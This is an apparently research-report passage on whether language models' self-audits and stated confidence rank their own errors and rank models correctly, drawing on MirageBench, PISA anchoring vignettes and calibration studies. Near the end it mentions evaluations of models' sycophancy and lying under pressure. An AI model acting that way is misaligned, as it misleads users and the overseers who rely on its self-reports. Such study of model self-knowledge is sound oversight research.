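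Pooling all the claims hides the reversal almost completely, because single claims vary between 0 and 1 while the models' averages differ by only a few points, so the within-model part of the covariance dominates. The same is probably true of MirageBench. Given its spread of self-reported and judged rates, the covariance over all claims would be negative only if the models flagged unsupported claims at most about 1 percentage point more often than sound ones. A researcher who found a clear positive correlation across the pooled claims of all 12 models would learn almost nothing from it about whether self-reports rank the models correctly.

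Social scientists have known about this problem since at least 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* compared correlations among people with correlations among places, using the 1930 US census. About 9.9% of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. This reversal can happen when immigrants settle mainly in states where other residents are unusually literate.

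Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is now known as the ecological fallacy. Robinson traced it to the information that averages leave out. A state's totals show how many residents are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, and many different numbers would fit. Similarly, a model's self-reported and judged rates don't show how many of the flagged claims were unsupported.

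Robinson warned against using group averages to draw conclusions about individuals. People using self-audits are more likely to make the reverse mistake. They may see that a model's reports track its errors from response to response and conclude that the reports can also be used to choose between models.

The reversal is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population reverses within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that the paradox is more common than psychologists think, and most likely when they apply a conclusion from one level to another. Our two models are not a full case of the paradox, because the correlation across both models' pooled claims is still positive.

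Pooling larger units could produce a full reversal. Suppose a researcher averaged each model's claims on each of the six MirageBench tasks and plotted all 72 averages together. Averaging removes most of the variation between single claims, so the differences between models would affect the correlation more. If H − F were the same for every model and task, the correlation would be negative whenever H − F was below about 25 points, even though every model reported more errors on the tasks where it made more. Robinson also found that the correlation depended on the size of the units. It went from −0.526 to −0.619 when the census data were grouped into nine large regions instead of 48 states.

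Ordinary measures can show opposite relationships within and between individuals. *Investigating the Functional Utility of the Left Parietal ERP Old/New Effect*, a study of brain activity and memory, gives the example of sleeping tablets. People who take more tablets tend to sleep less, but any one person probably sleeps more on nights when they take one. We can infer little about who sleeps best from how tablets affect one person's sleep, because people who take tablets differ from those who don't. Likewise, we can't predict how self-reports will rank models without knowing how strict models differ from lenient ones.

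### How far thresholds could explain the 12 models

The self-reported rates of the 12 MirageBench models have a standard deviation of 12.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the judged rates. If the models all had the same threshold and an H − F of about 0.5, close to its values in the example, the differences in their errors would give the self-reported rates a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points. That would account for about 3% of the variance Sun and colleagues observed. The rest has to come from other sources, such as differences in thresholds, sensitivity or how each model split its text into claims.

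Large differences in thresholds aren't enough to produce a reversal, though. If strictness were unrelated to error rates, it would only add noise, and models with more errors would still report slightly more on average. The expected correlation would be 2.2/12.7, or about +0.17. By the usual approximation, a sample of 12 models would then give a negative correlation about 30% of the time, but one of −0.60 or lower less than 1% of the time.

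That makes unrelated thresholds look like a poor explanation, but the calculation treats the 12 models as independent. They come from only seven families, and counting each family as one case raises the probability to about 5%. The true figure is probably between the two, so chance could still explain the result.

For a reversal that we could expect to see again in other models, strictness has to go with fewer errors. Define a model's strictness as the share of claims it would flag in a standard text that every model graded. If H − F is about the same for all models, then

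covariance of R and π = covariance of strictness and π + (H − F) × variance of π.

The last term is always positive for models with any sensitivity. The total is negative only if stricter models make fewer errors, and by enough to outweigh that term. Because the judged rates vary so little, a weak correlation between strictness and error rate is enough. With the MirageBench spreads and H − F at 0.5, a correlation of about −0.15 would cancel the effect of real differences in errors, and a stronger one would tend to reverse the ranking. To match the relationship in the published table, the correlation would have to be about −0.66.

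We can't estimate strictness by subtracting each model's judged rate from its self-reported rate. A model with a low judged rate would look strict because we had subtracted a smaller number, so the subtraction itself would produce part of the correlation we wanted to test.

### Why might strict graders invent less?

Sun and colleagues propose that strict models are more aware of their own unsupported inferences, which also makes them more careful when they write. Lenient models label most of their inferences as reasonable and so are less restrained in making them. This would link strictness to accuracy, which is necessary for a lasting reversal.

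The audit comes after the response, so strict grading can't have made the response more careful. Some trait of the model would have to affect both the grading and the response. That trait might be awareness, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but it could also be general caution, which makes a model say less and flag more without helping it identify which of its claims are unsupported.

General capability could also explain the reversal. A stronger model might invent less because it follows the facts it has, and flag more because it audits more thoroughly. This fits the two models that contribute most to the reversal, since Qwen3-8B is small and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

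GPT-5.4-nano helps to separate these explanations. It had the third-highest self-reported rate and the third-lowest judged rate, so it is a good example of a strict model that invents relatively little. But its AUROC for ranking its own responses was only 0.61, the second-lowest of the 12 models. If awareness of its errors kept it accurate, its flags should have tracked those errors much better.

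It is also a small, cheap model, so overall capability doesn't easily explain its low judged rate. Caution is a better explanation, since the model seems to have invented less by making fewer claims and staying closer to the facts about the user. The judge found only 7,790 claims in its responses, the fewest of any model, and 30.9% of them restated those facts, the highest share.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is especially useful because both are small OpenAI models, with versions dated nearly two years apart. Both ranked their responses poorly, but the self-reported error rate rose from 20.1% in the older model to 49.0% in the newer one, while the judged error rate fell from 45.1% to 37.6%. The threshold for reporting an error and the error rate itself both changed without any sign of better self-knowledge.

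One model isn't enough to test the awareness explanation, but the other 11 don't support it much better. If awareness made models careful, those with higher AUROCs should have had lower judged rates. The rank correlation between the two, recomputed from the published tables, is only −0.15. Qwen3.6-plus had the highest AUROC but an above-average judged rate, while Gemini-3.1-pro had the lowest judged rate but only the ninth-highest AUROC. The weak correlation also counts against the capability explanation, to the extent that stronger models audit themselves better.

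The AUROC is an imperfect measure of awareness, because it is computed over whole responses and may largely reflect the type of task. It may also understate the awareness of lenient models. Qwen3-8B flagged little more than one claim per response, so many of its responses must have tied, which pulls an AUROC toward 0.5. Leniency can't explain GPT-5.4-nano's low AUROC, since that model flagged about half of its claims.

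The Claude, GLM and Kimi models that Sun and colleagues name as strict are also weak examples. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest self-reported rate, but its judged rate was above average. GLM-5.1's judged rate was only slightly below average. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low judged rate, but its self-reported rate was seventh of the 12, so it wasn't especially strict by that measure.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some differences in training. In five of the table's six such pairs, the model that reported more over-inference had the lower judged rate. In the sixth, DeepSeek's pro version reported more than the flash version and also had a slightly higher judged rate. But three of the five pairs include Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o-mini, and in a fourth, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, the judged rates differ by less than a point. These pairs therefore add little independent evidence.

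If the reversal is real, a shared habit of caution is the most plausible explanation, mainly because it is the only one that fits GPT-5.4-nano well. Capability may still matter for the oldest and weakest models. A researcher could test this by checking whether stricter models still invent less than lenient models of similar capability, but that would require a general capability score for each model, which MirageBench doesn't include.

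### The same reversal in school surveys

Education researchers have studied a very similar puzzle for years. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science, and also asks about their attitudes. Within most countries, students who report more interest in mathematics do better at it. But countries whose students report more interest tend to have lower scores. In 2003, students in Finland, Japan and Korea had high scores and low reported interest, and the reverse was true in Brazil, Indonesia and Tunisia.

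Kyllonen, Burrus and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Cultural Comparative Questionnaire Issues*, a paper for the experts planning the 2012 survey, set out the correlations between students' answers and their mathematics scores in 2003:

| What students reported | Within countries | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in mathematics | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Being good at mathematics | +0.34 | −0.20 |
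| Confidence in specific mathematics tasks | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Anxiety about mathematics | −0.33 | −0.57 |
| Educational resources at home | +0.26 | +0.67 |

One explanation is response style: students in different countries use the same rating scale differently. Some may agree readily with almost any statement, while others avoid strong answers or prefer to sound modest. These habits work like a model's threshold because they change the answers but not the attitudes behind them.

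The table gives this explanation some support. The reversal appears when students rate their agreement with general statements about themselves. It doesn't appear when they tick off things they have at home or rate their confidence in particular tasks, such as solving 3x + 5 = 17 or working out the price of a television after a 30% discount. Kyllonen and colleagues note that cultural differences tend to be smaller when questions refer to something concrete, which leaves less room for personal standards.

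Students in low-scoring countries reported more interest in mathematics and also more anxiety about it. This suggests that they tended to agree with any statement on the questionnaire, but it doesn't prove it, because weaker students have good reason to be more anxious.

Other evidence counts against response style as a full explanation. Kyllonen and colleagues describe attempts to measure how much students were trying to give socially acceptable answers, but none of the indicators worked consistently across countries. They also discuss a study of attitudes to science. Students in the most enthusiastic group of countries rated science's general value and its value to them personally clearly differently, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. They may have been more enthusiastic because careers in science were a newer opportunity where they lived.

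Students' tendency to choose the ends of the scale was also a poor explanation for the reversal. In the 2006 survey, this tendency differed between countries but had almost no correlation with national achievement, and correcting for it left the reversal nearly unchanged. As the covariance formula shows, differences in how people use a scale can add a lot of noise, but they can systematically reverse a ranking only if they are related to the quantity being ranked.

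Another explanation does supply such a relation. Students judge themselves against the people around them, so an average student may feel good at mathematics in a weak class and bad at it in a strong one. Where achievement is high, the standard for calling oneself "good at mathematics" is also high. This explanation fits students' views of their ability better than it fits their interest in the subject, which depends less directly on comparison.

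### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers measure people's standards directly by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes. Differences in the ratings should then reflect differences in the raters' standards. In one of the 2012 PISA survey's vignettes about teachers, a teacher sets homework once a week and never returns the answers before examinations. Students say how far they agree that the teacher is concerned about students' learning.

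Researchers then compare each student's rating of their own teacher with that student's ratings of the imaginary ones. With one poor and one good imaginary teacher, there are five possible positions, scored 1 to 5: below the poor teacher, level with the poor one, between the two, level with the good one, and above the good one. Suppose two students "agree" that their own teacher is supportive. The first also "agrees" that the poor teacher is, so the student's own teacher gets a 2. The second "disagrees" about the poor teacher and "agrees" about the good one, so that student's teacher gets a 4. The same answer gets different scores because the students have different standards.

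The method assumes that students apply the same standard to their own teachers as to the imaginary ones, and that everyone understands the descriptions the same way.

In *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017) analyzed the answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Where mathematics scores were higher, students more harshly judged the poor teachers described in the vignettes. The correlation was 0.65 for the vignette about support and 0.72 for the one about keeping order in class. Stricter groups therefore performed better, which is the link missing from MirageBench. The researchers had expected this because they thought high standards and high achievement reinforce each other. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation for models.

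However, the ratings of the good teachers had almost no correlation with mathematics scores (0.08 and 0.04). If students in high-scoring countries were only stricter, they should have rated the good teachers lower too, unless nearly everyone agrees that a good teacher is good. They may instead have been better at telling the poor teachers from the good ones, perhaps because they read the descriptions more carefully. Students who put the teachers in the wrong order had lower mathematics scores on average (454 compared with 481 for the vignettes about support). The share who did so on those vignettes ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. The apparent strictness in these data is therefore probably partly sensitivity to the difference between good and poor teachers.

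Adjusting for the vignettes changed which countries ranked highest for reported teacher support. Before the adjustment, He and colleagues found the highest support in Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia. On the adjusted five-position scale, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan. In a small trial for the 2012 survey that they also describe, the adjustment turned negative country-level correlations between attitudes and achievement positive, and strengthened the positive ones among individual students. *Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom* (2018) used a different statistical method on the 2012 data and likewise found large differences in standards between countries. Adjusting for these differences substantially improved the correlations between national ratings of teachers' classroom management and outside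 measures.

These results are good evidence that standards differ and that the differences affect rankings, but weaker evidence that the adjusted rankings are right. If higher-achieving students read the vignettes more carefully, their ratings of the poor teachers contain information about achievement, and the adjustment adds that information to the attitude scores. The adjusted scores could then correlate positively with achievement for reasons unrelated to attitudes. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* also found that the adjusted scales had different underlying dimensions from the original ones, so they may no longer measure the same attitudes.

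The support vignettes also had practical problems. Only 63% of students gave the three teachers they described clearly different ratings in the intended order. The vignettes were also mostly about homework, which the questions about students' own teachers hardly addressed.

The same method would be easier to apply to language models. All 12 models could label the same set of claims about invented users, after researchers had decided which claims were supported. The share of claims a model flagged as unsupported would measure its strictness without involving its own error rate. Unlike a single rating of an imaginary teacher, the labels would also yield a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so researchers could tell a strict model from a perceptive one.

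If the models that graded the shared claims more strictly also had lower judged rates in their own writing, that would support a real reversal. If strictness and judged rates were unrelated, chance would be the more likely explanation of the −0.60. The test would still assume that a model grades its own claims by the same standard as claims it is shown. Researchers could check this by mixing some of each model's own claims into the set without saying whose they were.

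## Do other comparisons between models show the reversal?

Some comparisons suggest a reversal like the one in MirageBench, but none firmly establishes it. Others find no relation between self-reports and performance, or find that more accurate models are more confident. Most of these studies measure stated confidence in short answers rather than flagged claims in longer texts, so a reversal here means that less accurate models are more confident.

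Several papers report a result that is easy to mistake for this one, which is that weaker models are more *over*confident.

### Overconfidence that shrinks with ability

Suppose one model gets 50% of its answers right and another gets 80%. Their average confidence could differ in several ways:

| | Confidence, weaker model | Confidence, stronger model | Overconfidence, weaker model | Overconfidence, stronger model |
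|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 90% | 80% | +40 | 0 |
| No relation | 85% | 85% | +35 | +5 |
| Weak tracking | 80% | 88% | +30 | +8 |
| Full tracking | 60% | 90% | +10 | +10 |

The weaker model is more overconfident in the first three rows, but only the first row is a reversal. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so

covariance of overconfidence and accuracy = covariance of confidence and accuracy − variance of accuracy.

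The total is negative unless confidence rises at least as fast as accuracy. Even models that all state the same confidence will therefore seem to become less overconfident as they improve.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect across questions of different difficulty. In its LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. The 11 models' average confidence was 34.2% on the one-year questions, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the 20-year questions, where it was 92.0%. Confidence rose only a little more than half as much as the true probability, so the models went from 25 points overconfident to 12 points underconfident.

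Researchers often call this pattern between models a Dunning–Kruger effect, after the two psychologists who described how people with little skill overestimate themselves. *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for it in early chatbots. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. The same pattern would appear if all the models were about equally confident, regardless of their accuracy.

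The code paper's statistics don't support a stronger conclusion. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.775 across six models, with a p-value of about 0.00000002, but even a perfect rank correlation across six models can't give an exact p-value below about 0.003. It gives identical figures for its comparison across 37 languages, where they are consistent with the sample size. The correlation also involves a different quantity, the gap between two kinds of confidence rating. That gap grew with performance, the opposite of a Dunning–Kruger effect.

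*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors on 1,000 questions that combine text and images. All eight models were overconfident on average, with accuracies from 27.2% to 63.5%, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the model with that gap got at most 40.4% right, and its average confidence was at least 86.8%. These figures don't show whether the more accurate models were less confident.

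### Comparisons that point the same way

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) does report a reversal. Twelve models answered 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made from 655 medical exam questions in three wordings each. Across the models, average confidence in correct answers had a correlation of −0.40 with accuracy (p = 0.001).

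That p-value is far too small for 12 models. It roughly fits 60 data points, one for each model in each of five medical specialties, but five points from the same model aren't independent evidence about how models differ. Recomputing the correlation from the 12 models' published averages gives −0.43. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

Results for pairs of related models are also mixed. Llama-3-70B was 15 points more accurate than Llama-3-8B and 23 points less confident, and the two Qwen2 models showed a similar reversal. But GPT-4 was more accurate and slightly more confident than GPT-3.5, and the same was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with Claude 3 Opus.

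LifeEval is a closer parallel to MirageBench because it shows both good ranking within models and a reversal between them. Within a model, stated confidence correlated with the true probability at an average of 0.94 for the five models trained to reason at length and 0.48 for the other six. Between models, higher average confidence tended to go with lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.65 (recomputed from the published table). If the models were independent, a correlation that strong would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

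However, ten of the 11 models performed almost equally, scoring between 53.0% and 54.5%, while their average confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly worse, at 48.4%, and it was rightly less confident than the larger Llama model (60% compared with 72%). LifeEval is therefore better evidence of large differences in confidence between models of nearly equal ability than of a reversal that would matter to a user.

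*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a small case study with larger differences in accuracy between models. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
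|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

(Accuracy and average confidence are for the plain version of the task. The correlations pool four versions with different introductions.)

The rank correlation between the models' accuracy and average confidence is −0.54, but with only six models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Unlike in MirageBench, self-reports also mostly failed to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the relation was weak.

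Lee concludes that stated confidence is better for predicting which model gave an answer than whether the answer is correct. The published means and standard deviations support this. If each model counts equally, differences between models account for about 61% of the variance in confidence. Within any single model, correctness accounts for at most about 7%.

Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but all of them used the same three texts, which don't fit stereotypes about age. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote a casual one about hockey tickets. A model that associates formal writing with adults will make the same confident mistake every time, so repeating the task adds little evidence about confidence on other material.

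*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found similar patterns in essay marking, with many more items. Three models marked 153 assignments under various set-ups. Average confidence was 60.1 for Claude, 76.5 for GPT and 87.9 for Gemini, with standard deviations of only 3 to 5.4 points. Higher confidence never went with smaller marking errors. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that 72,000 confidence ratings depended on the model and the experimental condition but not on accuracy, although accuracy predicted confidence in another of its experiments.

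These habits may not carry over between tasks. GPT-4o was among the least confident models in the study by Omar and colleagues, at 63%, but in Lee's study its confidence was 86% and its accuracy was far lower. Omar and colleagues made each model divide 100% among four options, while Lee asked for a separate confidence figure for each match. The way researchers ask for confidence could therefore change which models look cautious. GPT-4o also appears in LifeEval, so the three comparisons aren't fully independent.

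### Evidence that confidence follows accuracy

*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of China's nurse licensing exam, found that more accurate models were also slightly more confident. Four models answered 237 questions, and the study counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high.

| Model | Right answers | High-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 151 (64%) | 222 (94%) |
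| GPT-4o | 166 (70%) | 232 (98%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 202 (85%) | 232 (98%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 205 (86%) | 234 (99%) |

The models rank in the same order by correct answers and by high-confidence answers, apart from a tie. But with only four models, matching the confidence figures to the models at random would give this order one time in 12. Confidence also tracked accuracy only weakly, since the best model got 54 more answers right than the worst but gave only 12 more high-confidence answers. All four models were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger difference.

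*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), which had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search query, also goes against the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The larger and more capable models tended to be overconfident, while the small Llama-3-8B was often underconfident even when it was right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Claude, GPT and Llama models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Claude models, the overestimate shrank as general ability rose, which could happen if success rates rose while predictions stayed the same. Among GPT and Llama models, the overestimate showed no trend. That is mildly encouraging, because if success rates rise and the overestimate stays about the same, the predictions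 must be rising too. But the evidence is indirect, since Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by general ability rather than by success on these tasks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also tends to be lower in more accurate models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts a model had no way of knowing. The correlation between accuracy and ECE, recomputed from the paper's table, is −0.79. This could also arise if models state about the same confidence regardless of their accuracy. If every model stated 80% confidence on every question, the models with accuracy closest to 80% would have the lowest ECE.

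A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. Eight of the 15 models had an ECE below 0.10, so each one's average confidence was within 10 points of its accuracy. This is good evidence that many recent models can report roughly how well they do on a set of questions. It doesn't show whether their reports rank them correctly, because the eight models' accuracies were all within 14 points of each other.

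The same limit applies to the medical study from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 91.1%, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 to 0.127. They don't report average confidence, and the calibration errors are about as large as the range of accuracies, so the models could rank in almost any order by average confidence.

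GPT-5 was the most accurate and the second-best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate but ranked fifth of six in calibration because it was overconfident. Boie and colleagues caution that some models may use the 0–100 scale more conservatively, regardless of how well they perform.

### Questionnaires about behavior

A model can also report on its general habits instead of its answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about behavior such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras used the models' answers to score them on five traits, then compared these scores with ratings by 151 people who read samples of the models' responses.

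Across the five traits, the average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), which is an absence of correlation rather than a reversal. Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain the low correlation, since they were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Raters were most consistent about how guarded the models were, but the correlation for that trait was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people found it much more guarded.

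Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval also included zero. Self-reported wordiness barely correlated with how many words a model wrote (0.12), so it may reflect padding and disclaimers more than length.

Self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, agreed much better with ratings from other language models (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). MirageBench also relied mainly on a model as its judge. But a bias shared by the judge and the models it rates would make self-reports and judgments agree too well, so it wouldn't explain a negative correlation.

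Self-reports can predict behavior better under narrower conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers to a detailed questionnaire predicted its behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, if the model answered in the same session as the task. When the questionnaire and task were in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but still predicted behavior on two other tasks.

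### Screening out uninformative self-reports

If some models' self-grades carry no information about their answers, including them could distort any comparison. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who agree with everything or exaggerate on personality questionnaires, so they check for these patterns before interpreting the scores. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted these checks to 20 models and 524 test items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Withdrawing an answer is much like flagging a claim.

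A model failed the screening if it did any of the following:

- withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones;
- kept at least 95% of its wrong answers;
- withdrew at least half of its right answers;
- withdrew at least half of its answers to items on which at least 85% of models kept theirs.

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed the screening. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged −0.20 for these four models and 0.18 for the other 16, and it was significant in 14 of those 16. This difference is partly circular as evidence for the screening, although Cacioli treats it as independent support. Three of the four models failed because they withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which guarantees a negative correlation.

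The screening can also pass a model whose self-grades are useless. When Cacioli tried it on simulated models, it passed one that kept 80% of its answers at random. The rules detect extreme habits, so a researcher still needs to check whether the flags separate right answers from wrong ones.

DeepSeek-R1's failure was different from the others. It withdrew about 95% of its right answers and 8% of its wrong ones, so its choices separated right answers from wrong ones well, but in reverse. An overseer who noticed this could treat withdrawn answers as right. The reversal may also come from a misread instruction or a recording error, especially since the published table of R1's combined choices covers only 248 of the 524 items.

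Cacioli's data don't support the reversal between models. More accurate models tended to keep more of their wrong answers, though the correlation of 0.36 wasn't statistically significant. The stricter models were therefore less accurate, if anything, but a lasting reversal like the one in MirageBench would require them to be more accurate.

Screening also doesn't put the remaining models on a common scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed, but Haiku withdrew 49% of its wrong answers and Opus withdrew only 12%.

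## Does good ranking show that a model knows itself?

Good ranking alone doesn't show that a model knows itself. A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones because it reflects knowledge of the model's own abilities, such as a weakness in medieval history, or because it reflects which questions are hard for everyone. In the second case, the model's confidence would predict another model's success about as well as its own.

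AUROC2 can't distinguish these explanations, because it compares one model's confidence with its own results. Researchers need at least two models to check whether each model's confidence fits its own results better than the other model's results.

### Twenty models and a shared sense of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) made this comparison with 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. It used six sets of questions on general knowledge, academic subjects, contract law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Before answering, each model said, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without help such as a Wikipedia passage or the multiple-choice options.

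Ordinary correlations between such yes-or-no answers can be misleading. Suppose two models put 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the 80 easiest and the other only to the 20 easiest. They give the same answer to just 40 questions, and the correlation between their answers is 0.25, even though they agree about which questions are harder.

Tetrachoric correlation deals with this problem by estimating the correlation between the models' hidden confidence signals. It assumes that each signal follows a bell curve and that a model answers yes when its signal is above the model's threshold. In the example, the correlation would be 1, because in every disagreement the first model answers yes and the second answers no.

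Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how few underlying scales could reproduce the correlations among all the models. A single scale would account for nearly all the variation if 20 models shared one sense of difficulty, but only about 5% if they had nothing in common.

| Questions | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 55% | 29% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 17% |
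| Contract law (LegalBench) | 36% | 31% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 37% | 18% |
| Olympiad mathematics (OmniMath) | 36% | 21% |
| Competition mathematics (MathBench) | 25% | 12% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks the models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The academic questions fit this conclusion best. The legal questions have two factors of similar size, and the general knowledge questions also have a large second factor. Moran and Whiting attribute some of this extra structure to models that answer yes or no to almost everything, which makes their correlations hard to estimate. The method's assumptions failed for mathematics and programming, so they treat those figures as exploratory.

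A model that answered yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Across models, average confidence was poorly correlated with accuracy. This is what we would expect if a model's threshold for answering yes is fairly stable and has little to do with its ability.

### Does the more confident model do better?

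One shared scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because the remaining variation might be specific to each model. To test this, Moran and Whiting checked, for every pair of models, whether the more confident one on a given question was also more likely to get it right. They call this pairwise calibration, but in this report's terms it measures sensitivity. They scored it with Kendall's tau, another kind of rank correlation.

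The average was 0.025 on OmniMath, 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.072 on MathBench. So when two models disagreed about whether they could answer, their disagreement barely helped predict which one would succeed.

Covariances show why this can happen even if both models have a good AUROC2. Write c for confidence and s for success, and call the models A and B. Then

cov(c_A − c_B, s_A − s_B) = [cov(c_A, s_A) + cov(c_B, s_B)] − [cov(c_A, s_B) + cov(c_B, s_A)].

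The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own success, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's success. If confidence reflects only shared difficulty and the models are about equally able, the brackets cancel.

Moran and Whiting checked this by shuffling the questions separately for each model while keeping each confidence judgment with its result. Shuffling leaves the first bracket unchanged and makes the second about zero. On every set except MathBench, the shuffled data gave higher values of tau than the real data. The models' confidence tracked other models' success nearly as well as their own.

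The small correlations that remained could come from differences in ability. Suppose model A is compared with model B, which fails every question and always gives itself zero confidence. The differences in confidence and success equal A's own confidence and success, so pairwise calibration equals A's ordinary sensitivity, even if A's confidence reflects only how hard each question is. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlations disappeared everywhere except on MathBench.

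The MathBench effect was concentrated in pairs made up of one model trained to reason at length and one that wasn't. The median tau in these pairs was 0.129, while pairs of two models of the same type showed no significant effect. The prompt asked for a brief explanation along with the yes or no, and the reasoning models often used the explanation to try to solve the problem. Their yes or no then depended on how the attempt had gone.

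Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without exercising it. That definition is reasonable if the question is whether models know themselves. The distinction may matter less to an overseer, since trying a problem is a good way to find out whether one can solve it. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because it depends on a rough detector that looks for signs such as numbered steps and mathematical notation.

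Finally, they compared a model's own confidence with the consensus of all the models. They asked one or two models per set the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a confidence score. The consensus was the average of one yes-or-no answer from each model, apparently including the model being compared.

| Questions | Model | AUROC2, own confidence | AUROC2, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
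| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The consensus was better in six of the seven cases and equal in the other. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many opinions cancels individual errors, so a crowd can predict someone's success better than that person can, even if the person has some private knowledge. Moran and Whiting also chose models close to the median in accuracy and confidence, for which a consensus should work especially well. The pairwise results are better evidence because neither side benefits from averaging.

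### Do models describe themselves or AI in general?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar pattern when models predicted their own behavior. They tested 12 model versions on nine evaluations of sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure and other behavior. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then correlated each model's predictions with its measured behavior.

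| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
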